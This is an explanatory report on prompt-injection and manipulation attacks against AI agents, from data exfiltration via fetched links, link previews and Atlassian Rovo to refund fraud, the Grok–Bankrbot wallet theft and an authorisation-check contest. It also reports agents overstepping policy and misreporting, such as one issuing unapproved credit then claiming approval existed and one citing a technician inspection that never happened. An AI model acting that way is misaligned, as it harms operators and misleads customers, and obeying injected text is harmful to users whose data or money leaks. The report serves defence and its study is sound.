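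A gap in a different part of the rule became public in July 2026. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, tested whether the Claude app could leak what it remembers about its users. Claude adds a short summary of recent conversations to every new chat, and it can search older ones. Paul first asked it to open an address containing a name, and the software refused. But Claude was allowed to follow links on pages it had already fetched.

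An attacker who owns a web page controls its links, so they could offer Claude a choice of links and learn something from the one it followed. ZombieAgent works on the same principle but uses addresses in an email instead of links on a web page. In a test on Paul's own account, Claude's requests revealed Paul's name, employer and home town. Claude found several cover stories suspicious before one worked.

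Anthropic had been open about this part of the rule. Its guide listed fetched pages as a permitted source in September 2025, ten months before Paul's article. Willison quoted that list at the time and criticised two other sources on it but not fetched pages, which suggests that even an expert can easily miss such a gap.

Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It then fixed the problem by preventing the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. Willison (2026) and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* give matching accounts.

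 It is unclear how long Anthropic had known.

The fix makes Claude less capable at research because it can no longer follow a link from a table of contents to a chapter, or from a news story to the report it is based on, unless a search returns that page or the user pastes the address. The table applies the published rules to ordinary cases.

| Address the agent wants to open | ChatGPT under OpenAI's rule | Claude app before the fix | Claude app after the fix |
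|---|---|---|---|
| One the model composed | Warning, or a different site | Refused | Refused |
| A public article found by search | Opens if the crawler has recorded it | Opens | Opens |
| An established page linked from a fetched page | Opens if the crawler has recorded it | Opens | Refused, unless the user or a search also supplies it |
| A brand-new page linked from a fetched page | Warning, or a different site | Opens | Refused, unless the user or a search also supplies it |
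| An unlisted page whose address the user pastes in | Probably a warning | Opens | Opens |

OpenAI's rule is more convenient for someone following references through published work. Claude's suits people who work with new or unlisted pages and don't mind pasting in addresses. Claude's rule also has the advantage of blocking links outright, whereas a user can dismiss OpenAI's warning by mistake.

Developers who build on Claude don't get the stricter rule by default. According to Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a newer Chinese edition of the developer guide, the web fetch tool's default settings still let it open links from fetched pages, though developers can now switch off each permitted source separately. The tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or access key, unless the user or the operator supplied it. Developers can cap the number of fetches, but there is no default cap.

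Since 20 October 2026, an organisation's administrators have also been able to turn off web fetch or restrict the domains it can access for everyone in the organisation. These controls help, but if a developer keeps the default settings, the tool still follows links in the way Anthropic stopped in its own app.

### Link previews: the chat app makes the request

Many people now talk to agents through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, which often fetch linked pages to show a title and a small picture. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the AI security company PromptArmor, explains how these link previews can leak data. An injected agent writes a reply containing a link with private data in its address, and the chat app requests that address as soon as the message arrives.

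As with Copilot's images, the agent itself makes no request, so a rule about which pages it may open would not apply. Without previews, the user would have to click the link.

PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can message through Telegram, was exposed by default. OpenClaw has a setting that turns link previews off, and PromptArmor says changing it stopped the test data from leaking. Users lose the titles and pictures, which matters little in a chat with an agent. People would miss them more in a busy group chat, so PromptArmor wants chat apps to let developers control previews for each conversation. It also expects agent developers to use the settings apps already offer. The article includes no response from Telegram or OpenClaw.

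Email can create the same problem. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. When the user opened a message, any outside images in it loaded too. As in EchoLeak, this could leak data, including links that let anyone download the user's files. Willison does not say in his post how Microsoft responded.

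In both cases, developers need to check the agent's messages as well as its web requests, because other software may act on URLs in those messages.

### Atlassian Rovo: the same weakness in 2026

Rovo is an AI agent that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira (task tracking) and Confluence (shared documents). PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration in which a user uploaded a file containing a hidden injection and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo sent the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's website without asking for approval. Anyone who reopened the chat later would have seen only the suggested changes to the tickets.

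Radware had reported the same weakness to OpenAI almost a year earlier. Rovo's tool for opening web pages had no protection against addresses the agent had composed. By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published rules that would have blocked such a request or at least triggered a warning.

Atlassian let administrators turn off web search for their whole organisation, but the attack worked even with search off. The setting stopped Rovo from searching but left in place the tool that opens search results. An administrator who had turned off search to keep company data away from the web could reasonably have thought the data was protected.

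PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the researchers and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further despite several reminders. More than two months after the report, the flaw was still open, and PromptArmor published it to warn users. Publishing an open flaw also informs attackers, but customers could hardly protect themselves without knowing about it.

While waiting for a fix, customers can limit what Rovo reads, as they can with Copilot. They can start with the outside services connected to Rovo, because the attack could also reach data in those services.

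## Customer-service agents that can book, charge and refund

An agent can cost its operator money without leaking any data. Some customer-service agents have tools that change bookings, charge cards and issue refunds, and anyone who opens the chat can try to influence how the agent uses them. The attacker is often the customer, whereas in most of the Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude cases a stranger wrote the injected text and the user was the victim.

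### Direct injection by customers

When a customer talks an agent into a refund that the shop's policy forbids, the injection is direct. But lying to the agent is not always injection. A customer who falsely reports a broken vase to a shop that refunds broken goods is committing ordinary fraud, and a human clerk might have paid too.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested this threat with simulated airline customers who wanted something the rules prohibited, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, took the forbidden action in 42.5% of attempts when the customer had no particular strategy, and in 70.0% when the customer planned a deception around the policy.

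Newer models do better but still break the rules under pressure. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the written policy of an imaginary shop and 33 tools for running it. Simulated customers, who never saw the policy, then pressed for things it prohibited. On average, the agents took a forbidden action or made an unauthorised change in 17.3% of these conversations.

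One of the six models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's own tests. That figure is not directly comparable with the 17.3%, which is an average across all six models, but the type of attack probably explains part of the gap. The simulated customers told plausible stories over many messages, and little of what they wrote looked like an attempt to override the agent's instructions.

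Serving customers is the agent's job, so the operator can't solve this by having it ignore their instructions. A better starting point is to give the agent no more power than the customer has on the company's website, following the rule David C passed on about lowering a model's privileges. On the website, customers can usually see their own orders and ask for a refund, but they can't choose the amount.

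### A travel agent that could edit its own prices

Microsoft Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without writing code. For a demonstration in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable used it to build a travel-booking agent and filled the agent's records with invented customers and card numbers.

The agent had separate tools to create, look up and update reservations. It could also consult a price list for extras such as spa days. Its instructions restricted what it could do and reveal. It refused to tell the researchers which tools it had, but listed them all after they reworded the request.

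Tenable had chosen a lookup tool that returns a single record, expecting this to limit each customer to one reservation. But the agent could call the tool any number of times, and no software checked whose reservation it was fetching. When the researchers made a plain request for three reservation numbers, the agent returned all three records, including the card details.

The update tool was meant for changes such as new travel dates, but it had permission to edit every field in the record, including the price. The researchers used an injection to make the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

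These weaknesses came from how Tenable set up its own agent, and the company reports no change by Microsoft. Tenable advises businesses to keep sensitive data in separate stores, limit write access to the specific fields a task needs, and monitor what agents do. Without write access to the price, the agent could not have made the trip free, however the request was worded. Protecting the card details required a different control, checking that each reservation belonged to the customer asking for it.

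Attacks on weak agents that researchers built themselves don't show how common such agents are, but there are many targets. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of research presented in 2025, counts more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that the researchers found on the internet. They also demonstrated an attack that extracted an entire customer database through a customer-service agent modelled on one used by the consultancy McKinsey. The security company Zenity had built the replica and connected it to a test system, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Microsoft blocked the injection and paid the researchers $8,000.

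### A free flight from a simulated travel service

A test by the internet company Akamai involved a more elaborate system with separate tools for taking payment. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes an attack on Varda, a fictional travel service designed to resemble real ones. Varda's main agent talks to the customer and delegates work to two others, one that researches trips on the web and one that searches internal documents. Three servers provide the tools:

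- The flight server searches for, books and cancels flights.
- The payment server charges cards, issues refunds and lists past payments.
- The mail server sends email.

A database stores the bookings, payments and customer profiles.

Varda normally takes payment before booking a flight, and its instructions forbid it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. Amit got the agent to treat a payment as already made, and it booked a $602.24 flight free of charge.

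The booking tool required a transaction number, but the flight server never checked it against the payment records, so it accepted a made-up one. The server's developers had assumed that the agent would verify the payment. The agent relied on the conversation, which included whatever the customer wrote.

Amit recommends that the flight server check the number against the payment database before issuing a ticket. It should also confirm that the payment came from the same customer, matches the fare and has not already been used for another booking. For high-value actions, Amit advises asking a person to confirm through a step the agent cannot control.

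The article also recommends software that monitors conversations for signs of an attack. Akamai sells such software, and the other security companies whose tests appear in this section also sell protection for AI systems, so they all benefit when agents look unsafe. But looking up the payment in a database would have stopped this attack, and that requires no special product.

Varda also had a refund tool. Its instructions required a confirmed cancellation before any refund. Amit did not attack that rule, so the test produced a free flight but no fraudulent refund.

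### What a refund tool has to check

When a refund rule exists only in an agent's instructions, the model has to apply it while the customer argues against it. In one conversation recorded by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, a simulated customer returning a $129.99 speaker wanted store credit sent to a new email address. The policy required prior approval for this, which the customer didn't have. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, correctly refused twice.

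The agent then called the store-credit tool anyway, reasoning that the system would reject the request if there was no approval. The tool had no such check, so it issued the credit. The agent told the customer that this proved the approval existed.

The agent should not have tried, but a well-built tool would have refused. Ordinary software needs to check the order, the amount, the payee and the customer's entitlement against the company's records before any money moves.

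Suppose a customer buys a lamp for $40, sends it back, and then persuades the agent to request a refund of $400.

| Check | What the software looks up | Result for the $400 request |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Whether the order exists and belongs to the signed-in customer | Passes, because the order is genuine |
| Amount | What the customer paid for the lamp, minus any earlier refunds | Fails, because $400 is more than $40 |
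| Payee | Which card paid for the lamp | Passes if the money is going back to that card |
| Entitlement | Whether the lamp came back in time and the shop accepts returns of it | Passes, because a $40 refund is due |

Only the amount check stops this request, but the others would stop variations of it. The order check would block a $40 refund on a stranger's order, the payee check would block a refund to a different card, and the entitlement check would block a refund for a lamp the customer had kept.

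The amount check can be written as r ≤ p − s, where r is the requested refund, p is the price paid for the item and s is the total already refunded. Here r is 400, p is 40 and s is 0, so the software refuses. Three details decide whether this check works:

- The price has to be that of the returned item. If the lamp was part of a $400 order and the software compared the request with the order total, it would approve the full $400.
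- Earlier refunds have to count. Otherwise the agent could issue ten refunds of $40, each of which looks correct by itself.
- The agent must not be able to edit the price. In Tenable's design, it could have raised the recorded price to $400 first, and the check would then have passed.

In a safer design, the agent identifies only the item, and software takes the customer's identity from the login, calculates the $40 refund and sends it to the original card. This follows OpenAI's advice to have code supply any value the application already knows. Some legitimate refunds don't fit this design, such as $10 to apologise for a late delivery or a payment to someone whose card has expired. Those could go to a member of staff, or to a second tool with a low limit.

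Entitlement is the hardest check to automate because it depends on events outside the computer. In another conversation from Hashemi Rad and colleagues, a customer reported damage to a $1,899 sofa. The policy required a technician to inspect it before the shop could send a replacement and let the customer keep the original. The agent sent the replacement and cited a technician's finding as the reason, although no technician had visited. A check that only required a reason would have accepted this, so the software needs to look up the inspection record itself.

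For cheaper goods, the shop may rely on the customer's word or a photograph instead of an inspection. Software can then limit how much each customer may claim before a person reviews the case, but the shop has to tolerate some fraud, as it would with human staff.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also found that when fixed rules checked every tool call that would change a record, the rate of forbidden actions and unauthorised changes fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. The rules never blocked a legitimate action, but they could not take the conversation into account, so they missed violations that depended on what the customer had said.

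A second language model that did read the conversation reduced the rate further, to 6.6%. But in 8.1% of conversations with honest customers, it blocked a legitimate action and never later allowed it. A shop that turned away that many honest customers could easily lose more money than it saved on fraud.

### The bunq assistant: a stranger's text in a bank record

Customer-service agents also read records that other people may have partly written. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), of the security company Blue41, describe a test on the AI assistant of bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*.

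The sender of a bank transfer can add a short description. In one demonstration, the attacker sent the victim €0.02 with an injection in that field. When the victim later asked the assistant about recent transactions, the software retrieved the description with the rest of the record and gave it to the model. The assistant then showed the victim a fake request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

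The assistant could read the customer's transactions and write messages inside the bank's own app, so a fake request could mention real payments and look convincing. The assistant did not move any money in the demonstration, and an attacker would still have needed the customer to believe the message and act on it. Vissers and Van hamme do not say whether the assistant could make payments, but they warn that the risk grows as assistants gain more tools.

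Bunq already had filters against injection, but they missed the injected text because it looked like an ordinary transaction description. Possible remedies included giving the model fewer fields that outsiders can write in, restricting links in its answers and monitoring its behaviour. Vissers and Van hamme confirmed that bunq's changes fixed the flaw but did not say which remedies it chose. Withholding transaction descriptions from the model would be the most reliable remedy, but the assistant would then struggle to say what a payment was for.

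Checks on a refund tool would not have helped here, because the harm was in the assistant's answer. They matter when an agent that reads outsiders' text can also issue refunds. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform* (DTap), a 2026 paper on testing agents, demonstrates an attack on such an agent at a simulated telephone company. A user asked the agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, to summarise a forum discussion that contained an injection. The agent marked a non-refundable gift-card order as refunded, then returned a normal-looking summary. The attack also used injection through a tool, so the forum post alone might not have been enough. Either way, a check on whether the customer was entitled to a refund would have blocked it.

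### Air Canada: a wrong answer without an attack

The best-known dispute over a chatbot and a refund is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. It involved no injection. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

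Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused it. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Moffatt had asked an honest question and received a wrong answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. Checks on a refund tool would have made no difference. Air Canada's staff followed the real policy when they refused the refund, and the company had to pay because of what the chatbot had said.

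Companies remain responsible for such mistakes. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) reported that courts and regulators were making businesses pay for answers their chatbots had invented. A customer who tricked a chatbot into promising a refund would probably have a weaker claim. Moffatt won partly because relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable, which is hardly true of relying on a promise obtained by deception.

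### Has anyone obtained a real refund by injection?

No public report up to early December 2026 confirms a real refund obtained by prompt injection. In the closest case, IBM executive Suja Viswesan described a customer-service agent that ignored its company's policy and approved refunds by itself (Digital Today). The loss may have been real, but Viswesan did not attribute it to injection.

Other reports are even less conclusive. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, report more than $50,000 in rewards from companies for flaws found in such agents. They give a $4,200 refund as an example, but they name no company and do not confirm that anyone received the money. Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* warns that criminals could use injected shopping agents to claim thousands of refunds an hour. Unit 42 developed this hypothetical scenario with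 the help of language models.

Attackers have caused real losses through agents in other ways. In the Grok and Bankr case in May 2026, a public post led to the transfer of funds from a wallet. At the end of that month, attackers posing as customers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses (Krebs on Security (2026)). The stolen accounts included the Obama White House's. Meta said it had fixed the problem.

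Willison (2026) argued that the Instagram attack hardly counted as prompt injection, because Meta had given its assistant the power to hand over an account to someone who simply asked. The remedy, similar to the one for refunds, is for software to verify who owns the account before the assistant can change it.

The lack of confirmed unauthorised refunds is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Companies have little reason to announce that a customer talked their agent into paying, and they may not know it happened. In the sofa test, anyone auditing the shop's records would have found a replacement that a technician had apparently approved.

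## Grok and Bankr: a public post that moved a wallet's funds

On 4 May 2026, an attacker used a public post to take cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000 from a wallet attached to Grok's account on the social network X. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who mention it in their posts. It had no payment tool, but a second agent, Bankrbot, did, and it treated Grok's reply as an order to pay. The attacker later returned most of the money, but the case still counts as a loss.

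### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankrbot, made by the company Bankr, lets people on X trade or send cryptocurrency by mentioning it in a post. It can also create new tokens, which are units of cryptocurrency that anyone can issue. When an account first interacts with the bot, Bankr's software automatically creates a wallet and links it to the account's X login.

Grok's account acquired its wallet in March 2025. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot created the token in response. Other users then got Grok to launch 16 more. Grok's wallet received a share of the trading fees, which passed half a million dollars within about a week.

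By then, an outsider had already expanded what Grok's wallet could do. At the time, an account had to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens before it could create a new token. Grok's wallet didn't have enough, so someone from Bankr's community sent them.

Bankr's founder, known as Deployer or 0xDeployer, soon stopped the bot from responding to Grok, telling The Block that Grok was "not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". The OECD's incident monitor classed the episode as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so (OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025)).

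The money stayed in the wallet. That spring, the newsletter writer mleejr wrote in *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading* that only the login to Grok's X account protected it, and asked whether xAI would keep that account secure. The attacker turned out not to need the login.

### The theft

By 4 May 2026, Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club membership NFT, a unique token that can serve as a membership card. John, in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, reports that the wallet could do little by default and that the NFT unlocked Bankr's full set of tools, including transfers. Giskard (2026), which sells AI security testing, says the NFT also let the wallet bypass the standard transfer limits.

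The attacker posted an obscured message and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained a plain instruction for Bankrbot to send tokens to a particular wallet, and Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X account disappeared within minutes.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the transfer at about $174,000, as does John. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts it at $155,000 to $200,000. Prices of small tokens change quickly, which may explain the spread. The attacker may have received less than any of these figures, because selling 3% of the total supply of 100 billion DRB (Bitquery's *DRB (DebtReliefBot) Token on Base*) at once tends to push the price down.

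### What the ledger shows and what rests on posts

The transfer took place on Base, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that anyone can read. The ledger is good evidence of what moved and when, but it doesn't record why.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 3 billion DRB left Grok's wallet for an outside address | The public ledger |
| The attacker quickly sold the tokens | An X user's account of the later transfers, which others can check against the ledger |
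| Grok's reply triggered the payment | Bankr's statement and posts from the time |
| The attacker supplied the membership NFT | News reports, which disagree |
| About 80% of the money came back | A statement by Bankr's founder |

The attacker's original message was deleted, and John says nobody saved it first. CryptoSlate could not review it, so descriptions of its contents are second-hand. John also cites a post by Grok confirming the attack, but this adds little evidence because a chatbot can produce such a post by repeating what other people have written.

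Reports disagree on whether the attacker put the NFT in Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto, John and AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* say the attacker sent it as a gift, while CryptoSlate says the attacker found one already there. The difference is important because it determines whether the attacker gave the wallet new powers or exploited powers it already had. The ledger should show which account is right, because sending an NFT leaves a dated entry, but none of these reports cites one.

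It is also unclear how much the NFT mattered. CryptoSlate treats it as only part of the explanation. Bankr's current help page describes the original Club NFTs as "commemorative collectibles" that do not grant membership, but does not say when that became the rule.

If Bankr introduced the rule after the theft, it was a sensible fix. Anyone can send a token to a wallet without the owner's agreement, so if holding a token grants a permission, strangers can grant it. This would usually do little harm to a human owner, who can ignore the new permission, but it is dangerous for an agent that strangers can steer.

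### One system's output as another system's authority

Bankr explained, as quoted by BeInCrypto, that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. This rule works reasonably well for people because strangers can't normally post from their accounts. But Grok's account is meant to reply to strangers, and anyone can influence what those replies say. Bankrbot could correctly verify that a post came from Grok's account without identifying who wanted the payment.

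This is another version of Hardy's confused deputy problem. The attacker had no authority over the wallet, but Grok repeated their request from an account that did. Bankrbot could not distinguish the repeated request from one made by the wallet's owner.

Grok did nothing obviously wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the user reportedly asked Grok to translate a message and relay it to Bankrbot. Translation is a normal job for a chatbot, and the reply would have been harmless if no other software had acted on it. CryptoSlate similarly argues that a model can do ordinary work while the system around it gives its output too much authority.

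CryptoSlate suggests screening Grok's replies for text that looks like a command to another program. This might have stopped the theft, but xAI would need to know what every bot on X accepts as a command, including future bots from other companies. Bankr was better placed to prevent the theft because it decided which posts its own bot would act on.

Training Bankrbot's model to resist injection would probably not have helped much either, because the model received a clear payment request from the account linked to the wallet, and its developers built it to act on such requests. Copilot had the same problem in SearchLeak, where it received the attacker's words as the user's own request.

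### A safeguard lost in a rewrite

According to CryptoSlate, 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok so that one language model could not pass an injection to another. Bankr's developers did not carry over this block, presumably the one from March 2025, when they rewrote the agent.

Developers can easily miss that a safeguard like this is gone until someone tries to exploit the gap, because honest customers can still trade and send money. Before releasing each new version, they can run an automated test that sends the bot a payment request from Grok's account and checks that the bot refuses.

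The old block also covered only Grok. Other accounts on X automatically repeat or translate what strangers write, and any of them with a Bankr wallet could create the same risk. Bankr could refuse payment requests from all automated accounts, but it would have to identify those accounts first.

After the theft, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok. It also pointed customers to three optional controls:

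- They can restrict which internet addresses may use an API key, a password that lets a program connect to Bankr.
- They can limit what each API key is allowed to do.
- They can stop Bankrbot from acting on replies posted on X.

BeInCrypto presents these controls as new, but CryptoSlate says they were already available. An older copy of Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* lists read-only API keys, switched off by default, so at least one form of the second control existed earlier.

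The two API key controls would not have prevented the theft, because the instruction arrived through X. Turning off replies would have worked, but someone would have had to log in as Grok to do it, and Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The default settings mattered more because optional settings are poor protection for an automatically created wallet that no one was looking after.

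### Which limits would have changed the result

A later Bankr help page, *Protecting Your Account*, lists a default limit of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Those limits would have blocked the $174,000 transfer. An attacker could still have tried smaller transfers, but taking the full amount would have required 348 days, giving Bankr plenty of time to notice.

If Giskard is right that the NFT lifted the wallet's transfer limits, a limit of that kind would not have helped, because the attacker could remove it. Bankr's newer limits look harder to get around. Its developer documentation says that they apply however a request arrives, and that changing them requires logging in to its website. If the software can't work out a token's value in dollars, it refuses the transaction, which prevents transfers of obscure tokens from escaping the limits. The documentation does not say when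 Bankr introduced these limits.

A recipient allowlist would have blocked the transfer, because the attacker's address would not have been on it. Bankr now offers one, and by default a newly added recipient must wait 24 hours before it can receive money. The delay gives the owner time to notice an address that someone else has added. But the allowlist is off by default, so it would not have protected an unattended wallet like Grok's.

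Separate confirmation would have worked only somewhere Grok could not reach. Grok might have confirmed the payment if Bankrbot had asked in another post on X. If Bankrbot had instead required someone to log in to Bankr's website, the payment would most likely have stayed pending indefinitely, since nobody managed the wallet.

A read-only default would also have prevented the theft if it had covered requests from X. Bankr now makes new API keys read-only unless the customer chooses otherwise, but that setting does not apply to ordinary posts. If it did, new customers would have to switch on payments before they could use Bankrbot for its main purpose.

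An empty allowlist or a read-only setting would have been best for Grok's wallet, because there is no sign that Grok needed to pay anyone. Most customers do want to make payments, so a low default limit is a better general rule. They can make small payments without any setup, and log in to raise the limit if they need to send more.

### Why the money was hard to recover

If a shop's agent wrongly refunds $400 to a customer's card, the shop can sometimes cancel the refund before the banks finish processing it. After that, the shop usually still knows who the customer is and can ask for the money back, refuse further orders or go to court. Banks and card companies also keep records of the payment and have procedures for correcting errors.

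A blockchain transfer has no equivalent company in the middle. The network's computers check that the wallet's digital signature is valid, not whether the owner meant to send the money, and then add the transfer to the ledger. Ordinarily nobody can cancel the entry, so the money comes back only if whoever now controls it signs a new transfer. CryptoSlate explains that recovery then depends on the other party's cooperation, public pressure or the police.

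The attacker's quick sale of the DRB made recovery even harder, because the tokens then belonged to buyers who may have known nothing about the theft. AMBCrypto reports that the attacker returned 80% to 88% of the value in two other cryptocurrencies, ETH and USDC, but that official statements had not fully confirmed this.

Bankr's founder said 80% of the funds had been returned and the DRB community would discuss the rest. The missing 20% of a $174,000 transfer would be about $35,000. Some reports described the 20% as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected that description and called the case theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details.

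## A contest to rob a payment agent: the same attacks with and without an outside check

A spending limit or a list of approved recipients would probably have stopped the Grok theft, but nobody has replayed that attack with those controls in place. Uchibeke (2026) made this kind of comparison in *APort Vault*, published in September, by replaying 4,371 other attacks on 14 models with and without an authorisation check. People had written these attacks during a public contest to rob a simulated bank's AI agent.

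At the three levels where the comparison is fair, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Two smaller tests help show what such a check can miss. All three are demonstrations in which no real money moved.

### The contest and its five levels

The contest opened on 6 March 2026 with $6,500 in prizes. Players tried to talk five AI bank tellers into transferring money. Uchibeke's company, APort, which he founded and which makes the check, ran the contest. Each teller had its own policy, which ordinary software enforced outside the model.

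| Level | Teller | Payments the policy permitted | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Intern | Up to $50,000, to anyone | None |
| 2 | The Teller | Up to $2,500, to three approved recipients | None |
| 3 | The Manager | Up to $500, to one approved recipient, with a daily cap | $500 |
| 4 | The Auditor | Up to $1,000, to one approved recipient, with an audit code | $1,000 |
| 5 | The Vault | None | $5,000 |

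Players won a level by getting a payment through. The policies for the first four levels each permitted some payments, so players could win those levels without breaking the policy. Level 5 permitted none, so persuasion could not win it. *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, the account of the event by its organiser, Uchibeke, calls that level "unwinnable by design" and says that only a bug in the check could have produced a win.

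Some players felt misled, and one complained on the contest's page at CTFtime (2026), a site that lists security competitions, of working for free on a "fake prize challenge". Uchibeke replied that getting past the check was the whole point, and that the organisers had added hints but changed nothing important since the launch. Another player disputed this, saying that the recipient addresses needed for Levels 2 to 4 had not appeared until days after the start.

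The design of Level 5 also weakens the result that APort first publicised. Uchibeke (2026) reported in *Before the Tool Call* that players succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts at Level 1 and in none of 879 at Level 5. But the Level 1 policy let the agent pay anyone and the Level 5 policy let it pay no one, so the two figures mostly reflect what the policies permitted. The unclaimed $5,000 is some evidence that the software had no easily found bug, but little evidence of how a check performs when an agent has real payments to make.

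### Replaying the attacks on 14 models

The September study is much more informative because it ran the same attacks with and without the outside check. Uchibeke removed empty submissions and seven that contained personal information, which left 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions. He replayed each attack at the level it was written for, once with only the player's final message and once with the whole series of messages. The models came from eight companies and included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The study completed 225,964 evaluations, each a single run of one attack on one model.

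In the first condition, software executed every transfer that the model requested. Many real agents probably work this way. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software kits for building agents, found that the kits it examined control which tools an agent has but do not check each call by default.

In the second condition, the software compared every transfer with the agent's "passport", a record of the payments it may make. The decision can be written as

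D = authorize(C, P, Π)

where C is the tool call, P is the passport and Π is the set of rules for that kind of call. The check refuses the call if the passport doesn't include payments, if the recipient or amount breaks a rule, or if any of this information is missing. The conversation is not one of the inputs. An attacker can therefore affect the decision only by changing the call itself, for example by getting the model to name a different recipient. Uchibeke measured the typical delay at 53 milliseconds, which users would not notice in an agent that takes many seconds to answer.

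### Requests, payments and unpermitted transfers

The study counts several events separately, including payment requests, successful payments and unpermitted transfers. A payment request is a call by the model to the transfer tool. A payment is successful if the simulated bank accepts the transfer, which it would not do if, for example, the account lacked the money. An unpermitted transfer is a successful payment to a recipient that the policy did not allow.

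Level 4 shows why the distinction matters. Its instructions told the agent to process transfers that had a valid audit code and went to the approved address. With no check, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of evaluations, but nearly all the requests named that address, and only 25 of 34,972 evaluations ended in an unpermitted transfer. A benchmark that counted requests would have scored permitted payments as failures.

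A permitted payment can still be harmful, since all of these messages came from people trying to extract money. On 809 of the 1,293 attacks at Level 4, all 14 models paid the approved address when they received only the final message. Uchibeke did not judge whether the person asking was entitled to those payments, but a refund tool would also have to check that.

The study took its counts from the records of executed tool calls. Two other language models also read the transcripts, and one of them missed 35.6% of the transfers that those records confirmed. The many studies that use a model to decide whether an attack succeeded may therefore miss successful attacks too.

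### What the check changed at Levels 2 to 4

These three levels allow a fair comparison because their policies permitted some payments and forbade others.

| Evaluations at Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| With a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| With a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| With an unpermitted transfer | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some of the planned runs did not finish. Uchibeke also compared only the 68,970 cases that had run both with and without the outside check, matched by model, attack and form of replay. In these cases, there were 105 unpermitted transfers without the check and none with it.

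The check reached zero without stopping all payments. It refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers it examined, 148 of them because the recipient was not on the list. The models requested payments about equally often with and without the check.

If the software works, the count of unpermitted transfers has to be zero, because the check enforces the same passport that defines which transfers are unpermitted. The experiment tested whether thousands of strange requests could expose a flaw in that software, and it found none. The 140 failures are more informative about the models, which broke the recipient rule in about 0.18% of evaluations when nothing else enforced it.

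### How much a zero can prove

Seeing no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each independent trial has a probability p of failing. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

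The upper bound depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Counting each of the 69,297 evaluations gives 3/69,297, or about 0.004%. But those evaluations came from only 790 contest sessions, and counting sessions gives 3/790, or about 0.38%, which is nearly 90 times higher. Uchibeke uses the session-based figure.

That is the right choice because the evaluations are not independent. The 69,297 evaluations came from 790 sessions, an average of 88 each, as the same person's attacks ran repeatedly on different models. An attack that fails against the check once will probably fail when it is repeated.

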